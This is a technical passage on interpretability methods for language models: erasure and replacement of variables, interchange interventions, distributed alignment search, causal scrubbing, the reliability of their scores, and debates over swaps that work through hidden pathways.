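In *What Would Falsify It?*, Arshia Eftekharizadeh erased and replaced a variable along the same direction, at the same token and layer. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a cue, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The cue strongly affected their answers. The models then had to explain an answer, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation depended on which option the cue had named.

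For each pair of options, Eftekharizadeh estimated the direction that separated their cues, then replaced the value along that direction with the value from a run in which the cue named the other option. Eftekharizadeh measured how far this moved the next-word probabilities towards those produced by changing the cue itself, with 100% meaning all the way.

In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing moved them by 0.28% and replacing had no detectable effect. Only replacing had a detectable effect in Llama-3.2-1B (0.047%) and Qwen3-8B (about 0.01%). Neither edit had a detectable effect in Qwen3-1.7B.

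The result in the 3B model is odd if the direction carries the cue to the explanation. By Khemais's formula, replacing should have twice the effect of erasing when zero lies midway between the two cues' values. The result may occur because erasing also removes any constant part of the activation along that direction, which replacing keeps.

Another control gives further reason to doubt that the 3B result is an effect of the cue. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels for which option each cue named, then fitted another direction with the same procedure. Erasing along this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits of similar size. A random direction matched to the spread of the activations had not raised the same doubt, because erasing along the cue direction had a clearly larger effect.

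The 1B model's replacement effect passed the tests set in advance, but the edits along the cue direction were about 3 times as large as those along the scrambled directions and 12 times as large as those along the random ones, so their size could explain the difference in effect. Scaling each direction to length 1 doesn't make the edits equal in size, because an edit's size also depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction.

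These experiments don't show that explanations don't depend on the cue. Each edit affected one direction at one token, while the cue's own words remained in the prompt, so the model could still use them when processing later tokens. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer where the cue was easiest to decode (layer 2 or 3), which may not be where a model uses it.

Researchers can also test the deletion and addition steps of a replacement separately. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets out a design with one run that only deletes the old value, one that only adds the new value, one that does both, and one that adds a random direction at the same strength. If deletion alone accounts for most of the effect, the new value has contributed little.

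### When a variable can be absent

*MidSteer* (2026) describes erasing a concept as reducing its covariance with the activations to zero, and switching it as reversing the sign of that covariance. Erasing subject number therefore leaves the representation halfway between singular and plural. Whether that midpoint means "absent" depends on the variable.

Some variables have an ordinary value that means absent. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, includes LEACE only on its disease-detection data, where a value of 0 means the patient doesn't have the symptom. Even here, a researcher has to check that the edit produces that value, because LEACE moves activations to the overall average rather than the average for patients without the symptom.

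"Absent" is also well defined when z is the result of an optional step. For example, Gemma uses an extra step for off-by-one sums but skips it when the prompt contains only ordinary sums, so the model actually reaches a state without that step. The best way to remove such a variable is to set it to the value it has when the step doesn't happen, which makes the removal a kind of replacement.

Subject number has no such value. The closest thing in English may be a noun like "sheep", which has the same form in the singular and plural. Activations from "the sheep" could show how a model behaves when the text leaves the number open, and a researcher could check whether erased activations resemble them. But the model might still treat "the sheep" as singular or as plural, and a model that is unsure of the number differs from one that doesn't compute it. For a variable like this, researchers can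 get a clearer answer by asking which verb the model would choose if the subject were plural instead of singular.

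## Giving the variable another value: interchange interventions and causal scrubbing

To find out which verb a model would choose if the subject were plural, a researcher can run the model on a sentence with a plural subject, record component K's output, and substitute it for K's output in a run on a sentence with a singular subject. This interchange intervention performs the same operation as one draw of resample ablation, but the researcher chooses the source input for its value of z and predicts in advance which output should follow.

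### A swap with numbers

The model that computes a² − b² modulo 113 makes a good example because it has 113 possible answers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model squares both numbers and subtracts, and that K carries a². The test has five steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small algorithm $H$, which computes $A = a^2$ and $B = b^2$ and outputs $A - B$, all modulo 113.
2. Choose a base input, say a = 20 and b = 5. Then A = 61 and B = 25, so the answer is 36.
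3. Choose a source input, say a = 30 and b = 7. Then A = 109 and B = 49, so the answer is 60.
4. Work out what the algorithm outputs on the base input if A takes its value from the source input. This is 109 − 25 = 84.
5. Run the network on the source input and record K's output. Then run it on the base input with K's output overwritten by the recorded value, and check whether it answers 84.

The network's answer after the swap depends on what K carries:

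| What K carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the answer depends on | 36 |
| a² | 84 |
| −b² | 12 |
| Both a² and −b² | 60 |
| a + b, in a model that multiplies a + b by a − b | 103 |
| a − b, in the same kind of model | 10 |

Ablating K would lower accuracy in every case except the first, possibly by similar amounts. The swap gives a different answer in each case, and random damage would rarely produce 84.

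Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. For a set $P$ of pairs, each with a base input $x$ and a source input $x'$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,\,x')\in P}\mathbf{1}\Big[M_{K\leftarrow K(x')}(x) = H_{z\leftarrow z(x')}(x)\Big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the base and source inputs are always the same, this is just ordinary accuracy. The researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out that a model can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still score badly on IIA, because it solves the task in some other way than the algorithm does. The Boundless DAS results that Lepori and colleagues reported for this model are scores of this kind.

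Even a perfect score would not show that K carries a² rather than a. The answer depends on a only through its square, so inserting either one changes the answer in the same way. The nearest-neighbour test can distinguish the two, because a circuit that carried a itself would score only about 50% on it.

### Choosing the pairs

In the earlier worked example, where z = w = 1 on the base input, a source input with z = −1 and w = 1 gave the correct output for flipping z. The swap wrote back the values that w and the constant c already had, so K's other effects on the output did not change. If the source input also has w = −1, the change in w lowers the output by another 2 points.

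So the source input should match the base input in everything but z. For "the keys to the cabinet", a good source is "the key to the cabinet". A poorly matched pair is most misleading when a task has only two answers. Suppose the base is "the keys to the cabinets" and the source is "the key to the cabinet". If the swap turns "are" into "is", K may have supplied the number of the subject or the number of the nearest noun, since both changed.

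Matched pairs, however, can't distinguish a component that carries only z from one that carries other information too. If the source differs from the base only in z, the predicted output is the model's own answer to the source. In the arithmetic example, a source with a = 30 and b = 5 has the answer 84, which is also the predicted answer after the swap. A component that carried both squares would therefore pass the test, as would the entire residual stream if it were overwritten.

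Pairs that match in w measure the effect of z while w is held fixed. To test whether K carries w at all, the researcher also needs pairs that differ in w, for which the algorithm predicts that w keeps its base value. For example, if the base is in the present tense and the source is in the past tense with a singular subject, the predicted verb is "is". A component that carries tense along with number would produce "was".

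The choice of pairs also determines the score an irrelevant component would get. If z has two equally common values and the researcher draws pairs at random, z is the same in both inputs half the time. For those pairs, the algorithm predicts no change, so a swap that does nothing scores 50%. It is safer to report the score separately for pairs in which the predicted output changes.

### What a perfect match would mean

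Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set out the theory behind these tests in *Causal Abstraction*, which appeared in its journal version in 2025. Let $\tau$ translate the network's internal state into values for the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega$ translate an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(M_i(x)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}(x)$$

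for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that the translation covers, where both sides now stand for all the variables and not just the output. So it must not matter whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

The translation comes from running the network on ordinary inputs. The vector K outputs on "the keys to the cabinet" translates as "plural", because that is the algorithm's value for the sentence. If K outputs the same vector for some singular subject, no consistent translation exists and the hypothesis is false. A vector that K never outputs has no translation. The problem with zero ablation as a test of subject number is that, unless K outputs zero on some input, the intervention doesn't correspond to giving subject number any value.

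A high IIA is a much weaker result than an exact abstraction because it covers a sample of pairs, checks only the output, and tolerates some mismatches. *PLOT* (2026) therefore treats it as support for a correspondence on the pairs tested. Even a perfect score on every possible pair would fall short of an exact abstraction, because interchange interventions reach only some internal states. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that agreement under all such interventions amounts to an abstraction restricted to states that can be assembled from values that occur on actual inputs.

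### Learning which directions to swap

Swapping whole neurons assumes that z has neurons of its own. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that networks often spread a variable over overlapping directions instead. Suppose two neurons hold z + w and z − w. On a base input with z = w = 1 their values are (2, 0), and on a source input with z = w = −1 they are (−2, 0). Swapping the first neuron gives (−2, 0), which changes both variables. Swapping only the part of the vector along the diagonal (1, 1) gives (0, −2), so z becomes −1 and w stays at 1, as intended.

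Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions. Let $Q$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap changes the base activation $h$ only within the subspace that those directions span:

$$h \leftarrow h + QQ^{\top}(h' - h)$$

where $h'$ is the activation on the source input. With one direction, this is the replacement formula that Eftekharizadeh used. The difference lies in how the researcher finds the direction. DAS starts with random directions, performs swaps on training pairs, and adjusts $Q$ by gradient descent to make the algorithm's predicted output more likely. The network's weights stay frozen.

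The original method learned a full rotation of the activation space and then swapped the first $k$ coordinates. Later work often learns only the $k$ directions, which takes less compute, as in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts. The researcher still has to choose $k$, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over it. The subspace may miss part of z if $k$ is too small and is likely to include w if $k$ is too large.

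DAS trains directly on the outcome the test measures, so a good score on the training pairs means little. The test pairs should contain new words and sentence templates. Even then, DAS can succeed through a route the model does not normally use, which the next section discusses.

### Does the swap change only its target?

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this question. It contains entities such as cities, each with several attributes. To test a candidate subspace for a city's continent, a researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the subspace's value with its value from a run on "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". With the same swap in a run on "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French".

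The Cause score is how often the target attribute changes to the source's value, and the Iso score is how often the other attributes keep their base values. The overall score is their average. Cause and Iso play the same roles as Canby and colleagues' completeness and selectivity, but they come from the model's answers rather than probes.

| Method, on Llama 2 7B | Score on new entities | Score on new prompt templates |
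|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| A learned mask over neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. Huang and colleagues mostly use prompts that the model answers correctly, so an intervention that did nothing would have an Iso score near 100% and a Cause score near 0%. Its average would be about 50%, which is higher than the sparse autoencoder's and not far below DAS's. Under Canby and colleagues' harmonic mean, its score would be near zero. The two scores are therefore more informative when reported separately than when averaged.

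Ordinary DAS has no reason to leave other attributes alone, because its training rewards only the change in the target. When Huang and colleagues used it to find a subspace for a city's continent, swapping that subspace also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS adds a penalty for changing the other attributes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso},\,j}$$

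where $m$ is the number of other attributes. This greatly reduced the unwanted changes. But it couldn't separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, and none of the other supervised methods could either.

Some of those changes may not be side effects. If the model works out a city's language from its country, then changing the country *should* change the language. RAVEL's scoring counts this as a failure because its algorithm treats the attributes as separate facts. When two variables change together, they may share a subspace, or one may help determine the other. Swapping each one in turn can help distinguish these explanations. If swapping the country changes the language but swapping the language doesn't change the country, the second explanation is more likely.

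*MIB* extended these comparisons to newer models and other tasks in 2025. In its multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves that option's letter. Some source questions differ from the base question in both the right option's position and the letters used. For these pairs, the two hypotheses predict different outputs: swapping in the source's position should produce the base question's letter at that position, while swapping in the source's letter should produce the source's own answer.

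These are the IIA scores at the best layer for each method:

| Variable and model | Whole vector | Mask over neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right option, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Position of the right option, Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 82% | 84% |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 71% | 85% |
| Language of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 56% | 58% | 70% |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 58% | 65% |
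| Carried digit in addition, Gemma 2 2B | 35% | 43% | 35% |

The option questions are easy school science questions. The first row shows the blind spot of matched pairs in practice. For the letter, the algorithm always predicts the source's answer, so copying the whole vector from the source scores 100% without isolating anything. In the other rows, copying the whole vector does worse than DAS or ties with it.

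The carried digit is the 1 that people carry to the tens column. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, removing the carry should give 32, which differs from both sums' answers, 42 and 77. But *MIB* also uses pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, where removing the carry from the first sum gives 82, the answer to the second. If the other pairs of this kind work the same way, copying the whole vector would give the right answer on about half of the full set. Compared with that, 65% in Llama is weak evidence of a carry variable. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions can't capture.

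*MIB*'s other track ranks methods for finding circuits, and its scores do not answer this question. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) lead that track in *Matryoshka Attribution*, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. They also report an interchange intervention accuracy, but they compute it by swapping everything *outside* the circuit and counting a success when the model still prefers the base input's answer. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and involves no variable z.

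### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes z and tries to hold w fixed. One can also hold z fixed and change w. If K matters only because it carries the subject's number, then replacing its output on "the keys to the cabinet" with its output on any other sentence with a plural subject should not change the model's behaviour.

In the worked example, the researcher would draw a source input at random from those with z = 1. Half have w = 1 and leave the output at 7, and the other half have w = −1 and lower it to 5. The average squared error is 2, all of it from w. Plain resampling had an error of 10 because it also lost z, which accounts for the other 8. Holding z fixed while everything else varies tests the word "only" directly, which no ablation does.

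Chan and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The method takes a hypothesis about a whole network and makes every replacement the hypothesis permits in a single run. In one of their examples, a model receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D outputs whether either check succeeded, while component C and the third number don't matter. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A's outputs should be interchangeable because both first numbers exceed 3, but B's should not be, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not.

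The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. For each component that feeds the current one, it asks what the hypothesis says:

- If the component carries a variable, the procedure draws a new input on which that variable has the same value, and computes the component's output on it by applying the same steps further back.
- If the component doesn't matter, the procedure uses its output on an input drawn completely at random. Unimportant components that feed the same place share one such input.

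A single run can therefore combine material from dozens of inputs. Redwood Research measured how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L$ is the model's loss and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the labels are randomly reassigned.

Plain resample ablation chooses source inputs without regard to z, and a drop in performance suggests that the component matters. In causal scrubbing, a drop is evidence against the hypothesis, because the hypothesis implies that the replacements would not reduce performance. Causal scrubbing still uses plain resampling for components that are unimportant under the hypothesis.

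Causal scrubbing is a demanding test. Redwood Research applied it to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They had already found that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Adding a more detailed account of the first two heads preserved 88% of performance, adding one for the third preserved 84%, and adding both preserved 72%. For induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, the standard explanation recovered 35%. Revising the explanation to let the heads use more information, such as three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

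Causal scrubbing can give a good score to a wrong hypothesis. Like a probe, it can't distinguish subject number from nearest-noun number if the two always agree in the dataset. A hypothesis can also score too well because scrubbing disrupts components that work against the behaviour, as can happen when a circuit is tested alone. The method can also be too strict. It swaps only between inputs whose values match exactly, which makes it awkward for continuous variables.

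According to *Causal Abstraction*, a deeper difference from interchange interventions is that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose source inputs. It never gives a variable in the algorithm a new value, so it doesn't check that changing z has the predicted effect. If a researcher scrubbed K alone, K would pass the test even if it did nothing. The two methods are therefore complementary, since scrubbing tests whether K can be replaced when z stays the same, and interchange interventions test whether replacing K changes the output as predicted when z differs.

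Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, said in a later comment that it was fairly annoying to implement and made explanations look bad, which he thought was because they were unimpressive. The method was part of why the team abandoned interpretability research. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it with decent success on toy models.

### How certain is the score?

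An IIA of 92% from 200 pairs is an estimate, and researchers often report it without an interval. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats such scores as averages over a stated population of inputs and interventions. If a researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance and draws the pairs independently, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true score lies within

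$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the estimate. For 95% confidence, this is about 0.10 with 200 pairs and 0.04 with 1,000. Getting it down to 0.01 takes about 18,400 pairs.

That interval is no longer valid if the researcher watches the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks. A version that adapts to the variance of the results needs far fewer tests when nearly all of them succeed. For one simplified image classifier, it took 64 tests to establish that the score was at least 90%, while a version that ignores the variance took 1,141.

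The same experiments show how much a score depends on the interventions used to measure it. Asiaee compared a digit classifier with smaller versions that kept 64 to 256 of the 512 units in one layer, by swapping the values of randomly chosen units between two images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best of the smaller versions agreed with the original 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, the same version agreed 69% of the time, and none of the smaller versions came close to 90%. Papers that report such a score should therefore describe the swaps too.

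A researcher who tries 30 layers and reports the best one will tend to overstate its score. To correct for this, Asiaee recommends dividing the allowed error probability by the number of candidates, which widens each interval. Testing the chosen layer on fresh pairs also works. Running two methods on the same pairs makes them easier to compare, since the difference between their scores then usually varies less than the scores themselves.

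An interval can't show whether the pairs were well chosen. If every pair comes from 20 sentence templates, even a narrow interval applies only to those templates, not to English sentences in general. And as Asiaee acknowledges, a precise estimate doesn't show that the algorithm captures the network's structure.

### What a swap requires

To predict the output after a swap, the researcher needs a hypothesis about what z does. For a test of a single variable, this hypothesis can be much smaller than the full causal model that circuit probing was meant to avoid. The swap overrides whatever normally computes z, so the hypothesis need not describe that computation. For example, *MIB*'s algorithm for multiple-choice questions looks up the position of the right option in a table and models only the steps after that. For subject number, "the verb agrees with the subject" is enough to predict "is"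 or "are", but not how the rest of the sentence would change.

Suitable pairs can be harder to get. The researcher has to know the values of z and of the main candidates for w for every input. Unless the two inputs line up word by word, the researcher must also decide which positions correspond. *MIB* also discards any pair with an input that the model gets wrong. This makes failed swaps easier to interpret, but the results then don't show how z behaves when the model makes mistakes, which may be what the researcher wanted to know.

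The last requirement is a place in the network where a researcher can change z without changing w. Huang and colleagues found that how well this works depends on the layer. For a city's country, the Iso score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 of Llama 2 7B to 0.8 at layer 16, so a researcher who looked only at layer 8 would have concluded that the model mixes country with other attributes. A swap can also fail when the network has backup components. If two components hold the subject's number and the researcher changes only one, the two values conflict and the model may keep its original verb.

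A failed swap is weak evidence that the model doesn't use z, because the algorithm may be wrong about what z does, the subspace may be in the wrong layer or have too few dimensions, or a second copy of z may have kept the old value. Before reporting a null result, the researcher can swap the whole residual stream at the same position on matched pairs of inputs. If that doesn't change the answer either, the information reaches the output from somewhere else, and no subspace at that position would have worked.

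## Checking that a successful replacement used the model's own mechanism

An interchange intervention can change the model's output from "are" to "is", as predicted, through a route the model never uses on ordinary sentences. As with resampling, the swapped value comes from a real run, but there may be no input that produces the resulting mixture of two runs.

### Natural values in an unnatural combination

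Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates between natural states can produce a state outside the natural region. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take a source state at $c + (r, 0)$ and a base state at $c + (0, r)$, both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

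$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

This is about 41% further out than any natural state, but if natural states fill the disc evenly, only about 9% of random swaps land outside it.

Changing the shape of the region rarely keeps swapped states inside it. Suppose a region contains every state that swapping can produce. We can build any combination of coordinate values that each occur in some natural state by starting from a state with the first value and copying in the others, one at a time, from other natural states. Every step stays inside the region, so the region must contain all such combinations. The only convex regions that do are boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. DAS rotates the coordinates before it swaps, which only changes the required orientation of the box. A swap of subject number can therefore leave the natural region whenever the possible values along the number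 direction depend on the rest of the activation.

In Llama-based models, Grant and colleagues also tested DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and a method that adds the difference between two class averages. All three produced activations that were further from natural activations than one natural sample was from another. Grant and colleagues note that this doesn't make the conclusions of studies that use these methods wrong.

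### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A swap that moves an activation outside the natural region doesn't undermine a claim about the model's computation if the change doesn't affect later layers. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the swap adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and nothing downstream changes. A later layer might also depend only on the sign of a coordinate. Changing that coordinate from 4 to 1 may create a combination that no input produces, but that layer's output stays the same.

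Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that reads four numbers and adds up three units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{unit 1} &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
\text{unit 2} &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\
\text{unit 3} &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
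\end{aligned}
$$

A positive total means class A. Each class has two natural states, and the experimenter tries to turn a B state into an A state by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
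| B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the change, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the change, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions succeed, but the first one works entirely through unit 3, which is silent on all four natural states.

One possible safeguard is to move each altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and see whether the effect survives. In this example the effect disappears, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that divergence caused it. But the check gives the same result for both interventions, even though the second worked through unit 1, which class A does use. Both altered states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two A states. The circuit doesn't classify that midpoint as A, so a mixture of natural states can itself be unnatural.

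A hidden pathway can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a context signal and a third class, C. After the first intervention, the network answers A when the signal is weak, but it switches to C at a signal strength that would not produce C on ordinary inputs. Testing only weak signals would miss this error.

### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

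Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss that rewards a swap for producing a natural-looking state as well as the predicted output. For each swap, they find ordinary inputs on which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the swap should create, and average the activations from those inputs into a target $h^*$. With $\hat h$ for the swapped state, the extra loss is

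$$\tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h^*\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h^*).$$

In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight brought swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues trained directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Directions trained with a version of the new loss did better on the second group than directions trained with the usual loss. Across 30 training runs, runs with larger divergence tended to have lower accuracy on the new classes, and divergence explained 73% of the variance in that accuracy.

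The method reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and a small remaining divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The version that targets only the causal directions has been tested only on simple synthetic tasks. The method also needs inputs with the right combination of values, which were so rare in the Llama dataset that Grant and colleagues had to generate more. Its target is an average, so it can mislead in the same way as the midpoint in the small circuit.

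### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built an example in which a swap along a learned direction gives a perfect result for the wrong reason. Their network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

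Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected first unit supplies the information about the source, and the dormant second unit passes it to the output. Neither unit contributes to the output on an ordinary run.

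Makelov and colleagues then found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying who receives something. They used DAS to search for a variable that records whether the recipient's name comes first or second. The figures below are average reductions in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model now prefers the other name on average.

| Place of the swap | Whole activation | DAS direction | DAS direction without the part that later components ignore |
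|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the layer 8 MLP block | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output matrix cancels. Swapping the whole block slightly *strengthened* the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects, so the direction there looks genuine. (For the stream, the "ignored" part is what the three name mover heads don't read when they decide where to attend.)

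Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP blocks that sit between two components communicating through the residual stream. The block reads the stream, so some of its activity will correlate with the variable even if the block plays no part in the task. GPT-2 small's blocks have 3,072 neurons but write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the output. The output matrix can also write the variable's direction into the stream if something activates the right neurons. DAS only has to combine a direction that correlates with the variable but has no effect with one that can write the variable into the stream. It found a direction with an even stronger effect after Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers.

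### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and criticise both the test for illusions and the experiments.

They show that removing the ignored part can make a direction that both sides accept look wrong. In the small network, the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. Swapping along the full direction moves the output from 1 to 5. Swapping along the second part alone moves it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the genuine effect.

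That figure depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues leave the second part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, restores the genuine direction's full effect, and the output becomes 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make that direction look even worse. Rescaling also restores the illusory direction's full effect, because only one direction in this hidden layer affects the output. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. The check can't tell the two directions apart in this network under either scaling, so Wu and colleagues are right to distrust it here.

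They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction, and they would have reported 4% as a failure to find the variable. They warn that a percentage reduction can exaggerate a trivial effect. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for that name halves but the answer stays the same. The effect in GPT-2 was larger, since a 46.7% reduction at the average preference lowers the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a reduction of this size matters because several components share the signal, and three with the same effect would together flip the answer.

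A second set of experiments, on recalling facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is easier to fault because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, this tests only whether the model returns the source's answer, and the direction would probably fail on other facts.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as the model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP block could contain two signals that normally cancel. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the output is $h_1 - h_2 + 0.5h_3 + 0.5h_4$, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every natural input. Copying $h_2$ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) breaks the cancellation and changes the output from 1 to −1. Makelov and colleagues think canceling signals are an unlikely explanation, since nearly every block along the path would need a pair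 of them.

The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 stores the name's position. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP block. They conclude that the MLP block carries hardly any of this information.

### Planting hidden pathways

Neither group could say how often a successful swap uses a hidden pathway, because nobody knows the right answer for a real network. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases with known answers by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

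Liu and Chen planted units in the model, 24 at a time. Each unit computes $\max(0,\, u \cdot x - b)$, where $x$ is the input to a later MLP block and $u$ is a chosen direction. They set $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs zero on all of them and fires only when an intervention pushes $u \cdot x$ above $b$. If an intervention gives the predicted answer, but the answer flips when they switch the planted units off, the success came from those units rather than the model's own mechanism.

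Three of the four types of pathway pushed at least one unit outside its normal range. One type consisted of new units, another drove one existing neuron, and the third drove 64 existing neurons. The fourth type spread its signal over 128 neurons and kept each one within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions and compared methods for detecting successes that used the wrong mechanism. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

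An obvious method is to measure how far the swapped activation lies from natural ones. Two measures, distance to the nearest natural activation and distance from the local pattern of its neighbours, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and no higher than 0.62 on the other task. On the pronoun task, replacements that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that used the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the decision after a small change, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

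Their alternative looks at what happens downstream. They repeat the intervention while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it has on ordinary runs that give the same answer. If $m$ is the margin after the intervention and $m_{\text{held}}$ is the margin with the neurons held in range, the score is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{\text{held}})\big)}{\text{typical size of the margin on ordinary runs}}.$$

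Suppose ordinary margins are about 4, and a swap produces a margin of 3 in favour of "is". If holding the neurons in range changes this to a margin of 2 in favour of "are", the margin has shifted by 5, so the score is 5/4, or 1.25. The choice of "is" after the swap therefore depended on activity that doesn't occur in ordinary runs.

This test had an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 for the three visible types of pathway. Those scores are close to a best case, because the test disables exactly the kind of activity that Liu and Chen planted. When every neuron stayed in range, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. First adjusting later activations to fit local natural patterns raised it to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. For pronouns, it reached only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

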